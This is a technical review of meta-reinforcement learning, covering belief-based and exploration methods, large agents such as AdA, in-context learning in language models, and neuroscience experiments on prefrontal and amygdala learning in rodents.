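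The policy receives the activations of the belief network's second-to-last layer, and the belief network is not trained on reward. The baseline was essentially RL² with newer outer-loop algorithms. The belief agent beat the baseline on a bandit with 20 arms and 100 pulls. It did best when the label was the list of payout probabilities, and gained less when the label was the best arm.

Humplik and colleagues then trained agents on four harder families with sparse rewards. In one of them, a rolling robot searches a square for a hidden target. On every second step it gets a reward of 1 with probability min(0.5, 1/(1 + d²)), where d is its distance from the target, so it has to average over many rewards to estimate that distance. On all four families, the agent trained on task descriptions outperformed every agent without labels. The paper reports the results as learning curves, and the optimal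 score is unknown for most of these tasks.

Their hardest test was Numpad, in which the robot has to roll over the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid in a secret order. It gets a reward the first time it completes each further part of the sequence, and stepping on a wrong tile resets its progress. It has to remember both the longest correct sequence and its failed attempts to extend it, sometimes for more than 100 steps. Training used 90% of the 704 possible sequences. After the agent had found the first two tiles, its belief gave high probability to neighbouring tiles for the third, consistent with the rule that allowed sequences are contiguous.

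Every kind of label tested on Numpad helped, including expert actions and a bare index number for the training task. The full task description worked best, but the agent trained with it still did worse on held-out sequences than on training ones.

The Numpad agents also saw a randomly chosen part of the secret sequence at the start of each training episode. Humplik and colleagues explain that this helps the agent learn useful movements. It also weakens the circularity, because an agent can practise using a clue before it has learned to find one. The belief network alone would not have this effect, because its loss improves how the agent interprets the evidence it has gathered but does not reward it for gathering more.

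### Beliefs when rewards are rare

VariBAD's decoder learns little from rewards when almost every reward is the same. In Zhang and Qian (2025), *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the proposed remedy is to train a second belief on how similar tasks are to each other. Their agent, SimBelief, keeps one belief trained to reconstruct the current task, much as in VariBAD, and another trained so that the distance between the beliefs for two tasks matches

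d = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + W₂(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + ‖Iᵢ − Iⱼ‖₁.

The terms compare the two tasks' predicted rewards, their predicted next states and their predictions of which action led from one state to the next. The next-state comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Tasks with similar rewards and dynamics thus get similar beliefs, so success on one should help the agent with the others. The policy acts on an equal mixture of the two beliefs.

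Zhang and Qian tested SimBelief on six sparse-reward tasks, with three runs each. In three of them, a simulated robot arm has to touch an unknown position, or push or lift an object to one. The arm gets −1 on every step until it is within 5 cm of the target, and has three episodes of 50 steps. SimBelief adapted better than RL², VariBAD and three other methods on all six tasks, and the methods that rely most on reward did poorly on the arm tasks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new belief, because SimBelief also differs from RL² in its network and training algorithm. A better control is a version of SimBelief that lacks only the similarity belief, which did worse than the full method on all six tasks, most clearly on pushing and lifting.

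The SimBelief paper also reports that the method adapts to tasks outside its training range, but one of the two tests is easier than it sounds. In training, a point robot searched for a goal on a semicircle of radius 1 and got a reward within 0.3 of it. At test, the goals were at a radius of 1.2. If the reward zone stayed the same size, a robot that swept along the old semicircle would still pass within 0.2 of every new goal. The other test used target running speeds above the training range. It is harder to pass by repeating behavior learned in training once the new speeds exceed that range by well over the tolerance of 0.5.

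In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Xiao (2026) computes an estimate and an uncertainty from the network's memory and passes both to the policy, in place of a single summary vector. The network is RWKV, a recurrent architecture that can process training sequences in parallel, as transformers do, but needs only a fixed amount of memory when it runs.

The test is a small guessing game. A hidden label is +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The noise's standard deviation is also hidden and varies between episodes. The agent can wait for another observation, with a penalty of 0.05, or guess, with a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. How strongly an observation favors one label depends heavily on the noise level. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a single observation of 0.5 makes +1 about 67,000 times as likely as −1.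 If it is 1.2, the same observation makes +1 only twice as likely. Training used standard deviations between these two values.

| What the policy sees | Average return | Noisiest training conditions | Noise beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
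| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

With three runs per agent, the differences between the two recurrent agents are within the margins of error. The game also hardly tests memory, because an agent without memory earns 98% of the best average return. Xiao describes the experiment as a pilot, and it used simple accumulators in the style of RWKV rather than a full RWKV model. When Xiao also trained the estimate and uncertainty to match the true posterior, return beyond the training range was 0.634, compared with 0.650 without this training. This could be chance, or a memory trained to match the posterior for one range of noise may fit that range too closely.

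### Not counting the exploratory episodes

The belief objectives leave the reward for exploring as it was. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, changed that reward directly. Their method, E-RL², is RL² with some episodes of each trial marked as exploratory. The network still sees every reward as an input, but the outer loop sets the rewards from the exploratory episodes to zero when it computes the return:

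R at step i = Σ_{j ≥ i} γʲ · rⱼ · χⱼ,

where χⱼ is 0 in exploratory episodes and 1 in the others. Actions in an exploratory episode thus get credit only for what happens in later episodes, and a bad result while exploring costs nothing.

This changes which policy is best. If the known arm in the three-pull problem gives 0.65 instead of 0.55, the Bayes-optimal agent takes it three times, for a total of 1.95. Now suppose the first pull is an exploratory episode and only the last two count. Trying the unknown arm first is then worth 1.342 and taking the known arm first is worth 1.30, so an E-RL² agent should explore. Its average total over all three pulls is 1.842, which is less than the Bayes-optimal agent's 1.95. E-RL²'s objective is the right one only if reward during the exploratory episodes really doesn't matter.

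Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a grid with eight types of square. Some give rewards, some kill the agent, some need a key, and the colours and the effects of the controls change between tasks. RL² scored poorly and its results varied widely. They saw it repeatedly find one goal square and then stop exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of the methods they compared. It also solved many of a set of 20 × 20 mazes, which RL² solved only sporadically.

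The test favoured E-RL² because it matched how E-RL² was trained. Agents had three exploratory episodes in each new environment, and only the fourth and fifth counted towards the score. RL² was instead trained to earn reward in every episode. Its tendency to settle for one goal is still a weakness, because a goal found early in the trial would also have been worth using later under RL²'s own objective. But the size of the gap between the two scores reflects both that weakness and the difference in training objectives.

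### Paying the agent for useful information

E-RL² does not penalize the agent for reward it gives up while exploring, but the circularity remains, because exploration still gets credit only if the agent uses the results well in later episodes. Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains exploring and using the results separately. It assumes that each training problem has a distinct label, which can be arbitrary, such as a number for each kitchen.

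1. An encoder turns the label into a vector z, and an exploitation policy learns to solve the problem given z. This needs no exploration, because the encoder can learn, for example, where the ingredients are in kitchen 12.
2. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes whatever doesn't help to earn reward. The location of the ingredients stays and the colour of the walls goes.
3. A decoder learns to predict z from what happened in the exploratory episode.
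4. An exploration policy gets a reward at each step for how much that step improved the decoder's prediction, log q(z | τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τₜ), minus a small cost per step.
5. At test, there is no label. The agent explores for one episode, the decoder turns the results into z, and the exploitation policy acts on it.

One of their grid worlds illustrates the reward in step 4. Four coloured buses lead to four possible goals, in one of 24 arrangements. If z identified the arrangement exactly, finding out where the first bus goes would cut the possibilities from 24 to 6, for a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. The second bus would give 1.10, the third 0.69 and the fourth nothing, because the agent could already work out its destination. A map showing all the destinations would give 3.18 in a single step. Grey buses that never help to reach a goal would give nothing, because the penalty in step 2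 removes their destinations from z.

DREAM's agents learned to ride the useful buses and ignore the grey ones, and to go straight to the map when there was one. E-RL² agents did neither and walked to the goal, earning the same return as an agent that doesn't explore. IMPORT also receives the problem labels in training, but it learns exploring and solving the task together from reward. It ended up with the same behavior as E-RL², so the labels alone do not explain DREAM's success. VariBAD reached the same poor return after about three times as much training. Its objective could have taught its encoder where the buses go, but only after the agent had ridden them.

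Thompson sampling fails on this task even with the exact posterior. It samples an arrangement of the buses, then takes the bus that would lead to the current goal if that arrangement were correct. It never reads the map, because it acts as if it already knew the arrangement.

On a cooking task, DREAM was again the only method to reach the optimum, in both training and held-out kitchens. In a 3D environment, it was the only method that learned to read a sign giving the information it needed. Liu and colleagues averaged each result over three runs. They designed these tests so that exploring and exploiting require different behaviour, and they note that on the usual running tasks, trying different speeds is already the best way to explore. DREAM's advantage should therefore be much smaller there.

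On a generalised version of the small bandit, tabular DREAM provably needs fewer samples to learn to explore than tabular RL², by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. It has also been proved that the optimum of DREAM's separate objectives earns the highest possible reward in the exploitation episodes, provided the exploratory episode is long enough to reveal everything that matters and the networks are flexible enough. This second result depends on rewards during exploration not counting, as in E-RL². When every step of the trial counts, the best policy may not gather all the useful information, and DREAM has no way to weigh that information against the reward lost in gathering it.

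### Training or capacity

When one of these agents beats RL², the result shows that training on reward alone often fails to find better weights that exist, not that a plain recurrent network can't form a good enough belief. VariBAD doesn't use its decoder at test time, so it acts as a recurrent network with fixed weights that reads the history and chooses actions. RL² could in principle have found the same weights in a network with the same layout. The same is true of Humplik and colleagues' agent, which doesn't use its labels at test time. Liu and colleagues likewise hold that methods like RL² can represent optimal exploration but have trouble learning it, and Duan and colleagues' imitation control gave direct evidence of this on bandits.

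The argument applies to a network with the same layout, but the RL² baselines usually had a different one, and layout affects the results. Humplik and colleagues also tried training the policy's own recurrent network to predict the task instead of adding a separate belief network. This agent had the same labels but did worse than the belief agent on the bandit and on Numpad. The belief agent's advantage therefore comes partly from the labels and partly from keeping task-prediction training separate from policy training.

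Beck and colleagues' recurrent hypernetwork improved on plain RL² when trained on reward alone, without an added objective.

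## Large agents trained across many tasks

Most of the agents described so far had small networks and narrow families of tasks, so researchers could often compute the best possible score or at least estimate it. When a family contains billions of tasks, nobody can write down the belief state, let alone solve for the Bayes-optimal policy, so the main evidence of learning is that the agent does better on later attempts at the same task. According to Rentschler and Roberts, meta-RL researchers are also increasingly using transformers, which have no hidden state of the kind an LSTM carries.

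### Context in place of hidden state

A transformer keeps a list of past inputs, called its context, and uses it to compute each output. In meta-RL, the context holds the observations, actions and rewards of the current trial. It starts empty in each trial and the weights stay fixed, so any learning within the trial depends on the context, as it depends on the hidden state in a recurrent network.

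The transformer uses attention to look back at past steps. For each past step i, it computes a vector vᵢ and a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the sum of αᵢvᵢ. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the argument behind TrMRL, an early transformer agent trained in the same way as RL², that such a weighted sum can represent the current task. For example, in a two-armed bandit, let vᵢ have four entries, one for each combination of arm and outcome, with a 1 for the combination that occurred and 0 elsewhere, and give every past pull the same weight. If A succeeded once and failed once and B succeeded twice, the sum is (1/4, 1/4, 2/4, 0). Multiplying this by the number of pulls gives the four counts that an exact Bayesian learner needs.

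A transformer's context stores the past differently from a recurrent network's hidden state. A recurrent network has to fold each new input into a state of fixed size and loses whatever it doesn't keep, whereas a transformer stores the steps separately and summarises them when it needs an output. The context is a sufficient statistic even before training, as a list of every coin toss would be, so recovering the belief from it would not show anything about what the network has learned. A state-machine comparison like Mikulik and colleagues' would have to use the activations that the network computes from the context. The context also grows during the trial until it fills the window, and then the oldest steps drop out.

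Some designs combine a memory that adapts within an episode with one that aggregates information across episodes. The agent in *METTA* (2026) uses both to produce a summary vector for its policy.

### The Adaptive Agent

The best-known test of meta-RL at scale is the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind present in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The largest version had 533 million weights, and as far as they knew, nobody had trained a larger model from scratch with RL.

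AdA's tasks come from XLand 2.0, a generator of simulated 3D worlds that can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task has a layout, some objects, a goal such as holding a black cube, and up to several production rules, which replace objects when they meet a condition. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and gets a reward in every frame where the goal is met. The generator can hide rules fully or partly, and it adds dead ends, which are rules that use up an object the agent needs.

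In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates it and another destroys the ingredients, so the agent has to experiment. A mistake ruins the rest of the episode, but the next episode restores the objects while the agent's memory of the mistake remains. Trials in training had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each, and the agent's inputs included the number of episodes left. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a trial and the whole stay in a task an episode, the reverse of Duan and colleagues' terms.)

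Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's training method as model-based RL². Besides choosing actions, the network learns to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. Hoppmann and Scholz instead call AdA a transformer version of VariBAD, with an encoder that outputs a distribution over tasks. The first description fits better, because the transformer's output feeds the policy directly and the losses concern rewards, values and actions, not the identity of the task.

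### Choosing tasks and copying a teacher

Most randomly generated XLand tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of selecting useful ones.

No-op filtering runs AdA and a policy that does nothing on each new task, ten times each. It accepts the task only if doing nothing scores badly, AdA doesn't already score well too often, and AdA's results vary and differ from those of doing nothing. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's value estimates are most wrong, measured by the average size of

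r + γ · v′ − v,

where v is the estimate before a step, r the reward and v′ the estimate after it. Only errors in the last episode count. Large errors in early episodes may just reflect exploration, but large errors in the last one suggest that the agent hasn't mastered the task after its chance to adapt. Both methods greatly outperformed uniform sampling, and prioritised level replay was the better of the two, particularly in trials with many episodes.

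Selecting tasks this way makes the theory harder to apply. AdA's training distribution kept changing in response to the agent's errors, so even a perfectly trained AdA would be optimal for a prior that nobody has specified.

The larger networks also needed distillation. For the first four billion steps, training penalised differences between AdA's action probabilities and those of a smaller agent that had already learned from reward. Without distillation, a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. With the smaller transformer as its teacher, the larger one did clearly better, much as imitation helped Duan and colleagues' network on bandits.

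### People and the agent on the same tasks

Bauer and colleagues measure adaptation by the reward in the last episode of a trial, divided by the reward that AdA gets after further training on the test tasks. On 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, giving AdA more episodes raised this score on more than 80% of the tasks. With only one episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on one-episode trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse.

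They then compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. Because people can't clear their memory between trials, each person played each task only once, in a trial of one, two, three, five or eight episodes. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and trial length. Median scores rose with the number of episodes for both AdA and the people, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few episodes.

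The comparison between AdA and human players is better evidence of how quickly each improved than of how skilled each was. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also plotted each group's results relative to its own maximum. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because the controls were too demanding. Both also had a great deal of earlier experience, which for AdA included 100 billion training steps in XLand.

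Neither measure compares AdA with an optimal agent. The score is divided by AdA's own performance after more training, so the divisor is low on tasks that AdA never learns to do well. The score also counts only the last episode, which ignores the reward that the agent gives up earlier. AdA clearly adapts, but the scores don't measure how far its exploration is from the best possible.

### Longer memory and more tasks

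Bauer and colleagues compared networks with 76 million weights each in XLand. The transformer did best and a GRU failed to adapt, but letting the GRU attend to 64 of its past activations closed most of the gap. They trained each network only once because they saw little variation between runs. Access to stored past activations made the tasks easier to learn, but a better-tuned recurrent network might manage them without it, given Ni and colleagues' experience with badly tuned recurrent baselines.

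Scores on five-episode trials, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept rising as AdA's memory grew from a nominal 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though 1,800 seemed sufficient. The shorter memory fell short because the standard agent stores only 300 past activations in each of its six layers. The 1,800 figure assumes that each stored activation also carries information about earlier steps, so AdA's memory does compress part of the past. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the network can more easily use activations it reads directly than information implicit in them.

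The length of the training trials also mattered. Agents trained on trials of up to six episodes stopped improving after about thirteen episodes. Training on up to 24 episodes, with a memory of 7,200 steps, produced much better adaptation in trials of more than half an hour. A longer memory without longer training trials brought no improvement, because the agent hadn't been trained to use it. Bauer and colleagues take the benefit of the longer memory as evidence that AdA combines results from many episodes instead of reacting only to the previous one.

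They also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. Networks trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the gain was bigger for the larger network, which suggests that large networks overfit a small pool. Increasing the network from 6 million to 265 million transformer weights also raised scores, and raised them more in trials with many episodes than in trials with one. On these measures, the effect that Duan and Wang and their colleagues found in small networks also appears in large ones and increases with scale.

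### Three routes to learning in context

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a model with frozen weights to improve from rewards in its context. AdA acquired this ability through reward, but there are two other routes, and they give different reasons to expect a good learning algorithm.

| Route | Training data | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across tasks (RL², AdA) | The agent's own trials | High total reward over the trial |
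| Algorithm distillation | Records of another algorithm learning | Predicting that algorithm's next action |
| Language-model pretraining | Text | Predicting the next piece of text |

Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first random attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the steps before it. Because the policy improves during each run, the transformer can predict later actions well only if it infers how the policy has improved. At test time, the transformer acts in a new task, and its context fills with its own attempts.

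In the Dark Room test, an agent has to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room while seeing only its own coordinates. The distilled agent learned to find it and eventually did as well as RL², although it had never interacted with a room in training. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to explore, because its training data contained no learning to imitate. The context also had to be long enough to contain improvement, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

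A bandit experiment shows how the two kinds of training differ. The odd-numbered arms of a ten-armed bandit usually gave higher rewards during training, and the even-numbered arms usually did at test. RL² did well on the training tasks but failed when the pattern reversed, as expected of an agent with a strong prior. The distilled agent did almost as well as its source, a UCB algorithm, in both cases, because it had learned to copy an algorithm with no built-in bias toward odd arms.

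An ideal distilled agent is a copy of its source, not a Bayes-optimal learner, because the objective doesn't include reward. It can still learn faster than the source. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the records, the transformer had to predict about ten episodes' worth of improvement at a time, and it then needed fewer episodes than the source to learn new tasks.

In the third route, models are not deliberately trained to learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose answers improve as they receive a growing record of their own actions and rewards. The book calls this "(apparent)" reinforcement learning, and the caution is justified. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested six language models on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards in the record left the improvement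 almost unchanged, even when the instructions told the model to explore or to reason about rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts worked as well as real ones.

A learner that relies on reward should get worse when good outcomes are presented as bad. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents fell to chance without the reward input. The language models improved for some other reason, which an improvement curve alone would not have shown. Kwon and colleagues suggest that factors such as the distribution of inputs in the context matter more than reward.

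### Language models trained over several attempts

Since 2025, several groups have combined the first and third routes by taking a pretrained language model and training it with reward that depends on several attempts at one task. LaMer, the method that Yulun Jiang, Liangze Jiang and colleagues present in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives a model with 4 billion weights up to three attempts and stops after a success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which stays in the context for the next attempt. An action in attempt n gets credit for

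(reward later in attempt n) + Σ_{m>n} λ^{m−n} · (reward in attempt m),

with λ = 0.6 by default. The reflections get credit for the reward in the next attempt. The strongest baseline used the same base model and the same RL algorithm, and got the same number of attempts per weight update, but trained on independent attempts.

| Game | Training | Solved within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
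| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Independent attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | Across attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | Across attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | Independent attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | Across attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer starts lower than the baseline and ends higher, which is consistent with giving up some early success to gain information. But these figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they can rise without any learning. An agent with no memory and an independent 44.1% chance of success on each attempt would solve 83% of tasks within three attempts. The baseline gains little because it makes nearly the same moves each time, and Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts were more varied. Some of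 LaMer's advantage may therefore come from variety alone.

Varying what the agent carries between attempts gives better evidence that the memory matters. With only its reflections, the agent solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, against 34.8% with only the record of its moves. Reflections alone also did better than reflections and moves together on all three games. A short summary was therefore more useful than the complete record, whereas AdA's design favored direct access to the past. Sokoban hides nothing from the player, so the agent has no unknown task to form beliefs about, and a perfect planner would gain nothing from a second attempt. The gain there more likely comes from ruling out plans that failed.

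The unseen household tasks in the LaMer experiments resembled the training ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, ran a harder test of transfer, using entirely different games. They trained on rock-paper-scissors, MineSweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested on navigating a maze and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback. Every trial had three episodes, the reward was the number of successes, and the context kept the full record with no reflections. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, in average success on the two test games. It also did far better than the same kind of model trained on single attempts.

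These methods have different objectives, which affects exploration. LaMer's objective rewards a single success, preferably early, while Lin and colleagues reward repeated success, so what the model learns from winning once is still useful. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents against a pool of opponents and uses only the final episode's reward, so agents can explore in earlier episodes without losing reward, as in E-RL². *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies training across attempts to agents that search for answers to questions, partly because a model's independent attempts often repeat the same wrong answer.

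Other groups link different tasks through hidden structure that the tasks share. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports rewards at each position in a sequence of tasks from the same environment. On a grid world with hidden rules, training raised the reward on the first task from 0.18 to 0.45 and on the fourth from 0.28 to 0.76. The rise on the first task reflects a better starting strategy. The gap between the first and fourth tasks, which grew from 0.10 to 0.31, is what the agent gains from experience in context. Performance also improved somewhat in environments absent from training. In *LatentGym* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained on sequences of ten linked tasks improved from the first task to the last in every environment. When trained on single tasks, the same model got worse over the sequence in five of the six environments. Ordinary RL on single tasks therefore doesn't teach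 a model to improve across a sequence, at least at this size.

### Different procedures behind the same curve

An agent can improve over attempts by updating a belief about the task, as the theory of RL² predicts. It can also try things at random until one works and then repeat it, recognise a task from training and recall the answer, or avoid whatever it did last time. The rules in XLand are mostly deterministic, so repeating successes and avoiding failures would improve an agent's results considerably without any estimate of probabilities. Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's early episodes as hypothesis-driven exploration, but they infer this from its movements, and an agent that tried untested combinations in no particular order might look much the same.

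In one experiment, a better-trained agent controlled the avatar in the first episode while AdA's memory recorded the observations, and AdA then took over. AdA did better than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the demonstrator. AdA had never been trained with such a takeover, so its behaviour must depend on what is in its memory and not just on how many attempts it has had.

Kwon and colleagues' results concern models that learn directly from raw records, but their reward test would be equally informative on language models trained across attempts. If flipping the rewards left LaMer's gains intact, LaMer would not be learning from the rewards. Games with few possible answers also allow an exact check. In Mastermind, a program can list every sequence that still fits the feedback. A guess outside that list can be useful early on, because it may separate the remaining candidates,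 but on the last guess it is always a mistake. Counting these mistakes would show how much of the evidence in its context the model uses.

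## Evidence from animals and brain recordings

When an animal gets better at a task, its behaviour does not show whether its synapses (the connections between neurons, analogous to weights) have changed or only its brain activity. *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposed that brains learn in both ways, as RL² agents do, and that slow changes to synapses create a faster learning algorithm that runs in brain activity. Researchers have since tested the idea by blocking synaptic change and brain activity separately.

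### Dopamine as the outer loop

In the standard account of reward learning, neurons that release dopamine signal a reward prediction error, r + γ · v′ − v, the same quantity used to measure the errors in AdA's value estimates. The error changes synapses in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. This learning is model-free, like RL²'s outer loop.

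Two sets of findings fit this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent actions and rewards and the current value of each option, as if they ran a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure that the simple learning rule could not produce.

Wang and colleagues argued that both findings follow if the prefrontal circuit is recurrent, dopamine trains its synapses, and the animal faces a series of related tasks. The parts of RL² would then correspond to parts of the brain as follows.

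| RL² | Brain |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Prefrontal cortex, with the connected parts of the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and thalamus |
| Weights | Synapses in that circuit |
| Hidden state | Neural activity in that circuit |
| Error signal of the outer loop | Dopamine |
| Last reward as an input | A sensation such as the taste of juice, or dopamine itself |

To test the proposal, they trained LSTMs on six tasks from published experiments with animals and people, froze the weights, and compared the networks' results with the published ones. They looked for qualitative resemblance and did not fit the networks to the data. They ran no new animal experiments.

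### Three simulations

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side switched without warning. Suppose the left target has been giving a reward of 1 and now gives nothing. A learner that updates only the target it just tried, with a learning rate of 0.5, values the left target at 0.5 and the right at 0. If the two targets are equally likely to appear next, it expects a reward of 0.25, so the appearance of the right target produces a prediction error of −0.25. A learner that has learned that one side is always rewarded now values the left target at 0 and the right at 1. It expects 0.5, so the appearance of the right target produces an error of +0.5.

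The monkeys' dopamine neurons and the network's prediction errors both responded like the second learner. The network estimates value from its hidden state, which switched as soon as one result showed that the sides had swapped. The dopamine neurons differed from the network in responding more weakly to inferred values than to experienced ones. The network's responses to the two kinds of value were similar, as were responses recorded in other monkeys from another brain region, the lateral habenula.

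The second simulation used the two-step task, on which the 2016 agents had already made model-based choices. Brain scans of people doing this task had found prediction errors in the striatum that reflected model-based learning. In the network, the errors of a model-based algorithm explained 89% of the variance in the network's own errors, and model-free errors explained essentially no additional variance. People showed a mixture of the two kinds of learning, while the network was purely model-based. The model-based algorithm also kept a Bayesian estimate of which second-stage state was better, so the match doesn't show whether the network plans or works like the Bayesian learner that Akam and colleagues had simulated, which does not plan.

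The third simulation was based on an experiment in which Stopper and colleagues controlled dopamine release in rats. The rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. Blocking dopamine when the large reward arrived made rats choose the risky lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. In the standard account, these interventions acted as false error signals that changed the rats' synapses.

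Wang and colleagues gave the part of the network that chose actions the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, then altered that input. For example, when the risky arm delivered its reward of 4, they subtracted 4 from the error. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' had, although its weights were frozen. The rat results could therefore reflect either a change in synapses or a change in activity alone. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to prevent synapses from changing.

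### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice chose between licking a left and a right port for water. One port was more likely to give water, and the better port changed without a signal every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards.

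The researchers gave some mice a protein that, when lit, blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. This prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections as they are, so the light could not erase what a mouse had already learned. In other mice, they silenced activity in the same region by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons.

| Intervention | Mice | Effect |
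|---|---|---|
| Block synaptic strengthening after every choice for 30 sessions | Beginners | No difference in the first five sessions, then slower learning than in control mice |
| Block synaptic strengthening in every other session | Experts | No detectable change |
| Silence activity before about 13% of choices | Experts | Reward history lost most of its influence on those choices |

As the two-loop account predicts, learning across sessions needed synaptic change in this region, while expert mice needed activity in the region to learn within a session. Five recurrent networks trained on the same task also relied less on past rewards when Hattori and colleagues silenced 30% of the networks' units just before a choice. In both mice and networks, signals about the value of the two options and the influence of past rewards on choices became more stable over training.

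The result for experts comes from five mice and covers one form of plasticity in one region. Expert mice could still have learned within a session through synapses elsewhere, or through short-term changes that the protein does not block. Silencing mostly affected the next choice, after which the mice used their reward history again. If that history had been stored only in the silenced activity, they would have had to rebuild it from new trials, so the silencing only partly resembles erasing a hidden state. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain the values, and the silencing may also have been incomplete.

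Researchers disagree about what the orbitofrontal signals are for. Miller, Botvinick and Brody argue that they serve learning in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022). Botvinick also helped originate the prefrontal theory. But in Hattori's mice, silencing the region only in the seconds just before a choice weakened the influence of past rewards, which is hard to explain if its signals serve learning alone.

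### A similar shift in the amygdala

In the preprint *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) found the same separation outside the prefrontal cortex. Mice smelled odours, some of which predicted water, and licked in anticipation. The meaning of the odours stayed the same for some mice and reversed in the middle of every session for others.

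When an odour began to predict water, mice at first learned the change slowly, with a time constant of about 80 odour presentations. After many reversals, the time constant fell to 2.4. Injecting a CaMKII blocker into the basolateral amygdala impaired learning on the first day but had no effect on mice experienced with reversals. Silencing the region impaired both groups, so the experienced mice still used it.

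The mice that learned faster also forgot faster. Mice trained with stable odour rules remembered them after an eight-day break, while mice used to reversals forgot the current rule after one day, or after a five-minute pause within a session. This is independent evidence that the mice used to reversals stored the rule in neural activity, which should fade sooner than a change in synapses.

RL² freezes a network's weights after training, but brains never do this, so Lee and colleagues trained recurrent networks whose weights changed at every step. These networks also moved from slow to fast learning when the odours' values kept reversing. Setting their learning rate to zero then did not affect the fast learning, but it stopped networks trained on odours with stable values from learning a new value. The inner loop can therefore form while the weights are still changing, and freezing them is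 a way to detect it. The mice had no choices to make, so the study concerns value updating and does not address exploration.

Recordings from rats offer less direct support. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) trained four rats to forage in a maze where each patch ran low as they used it and refilled when they left. They decoded the value of leaving a patch from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Early in training, this value fell after a reward, but once the rats had learned the rule, it rose even after a reward. In three of the four rats, activity also reset more strongly after learning when they entered a refilled patch, before they knew whether they would be rewarded. The two-loop account predicts that learning the rule would change how activity responds to rewards, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether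 synaptic change was the cause.

### What trains the cortex

None of these three animal studies manipulated dopamine to test whether it trains the fast learner. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, activated or inhibited dopamine neurons when mice learned the outcome of a two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choices, but neither manipulation did.

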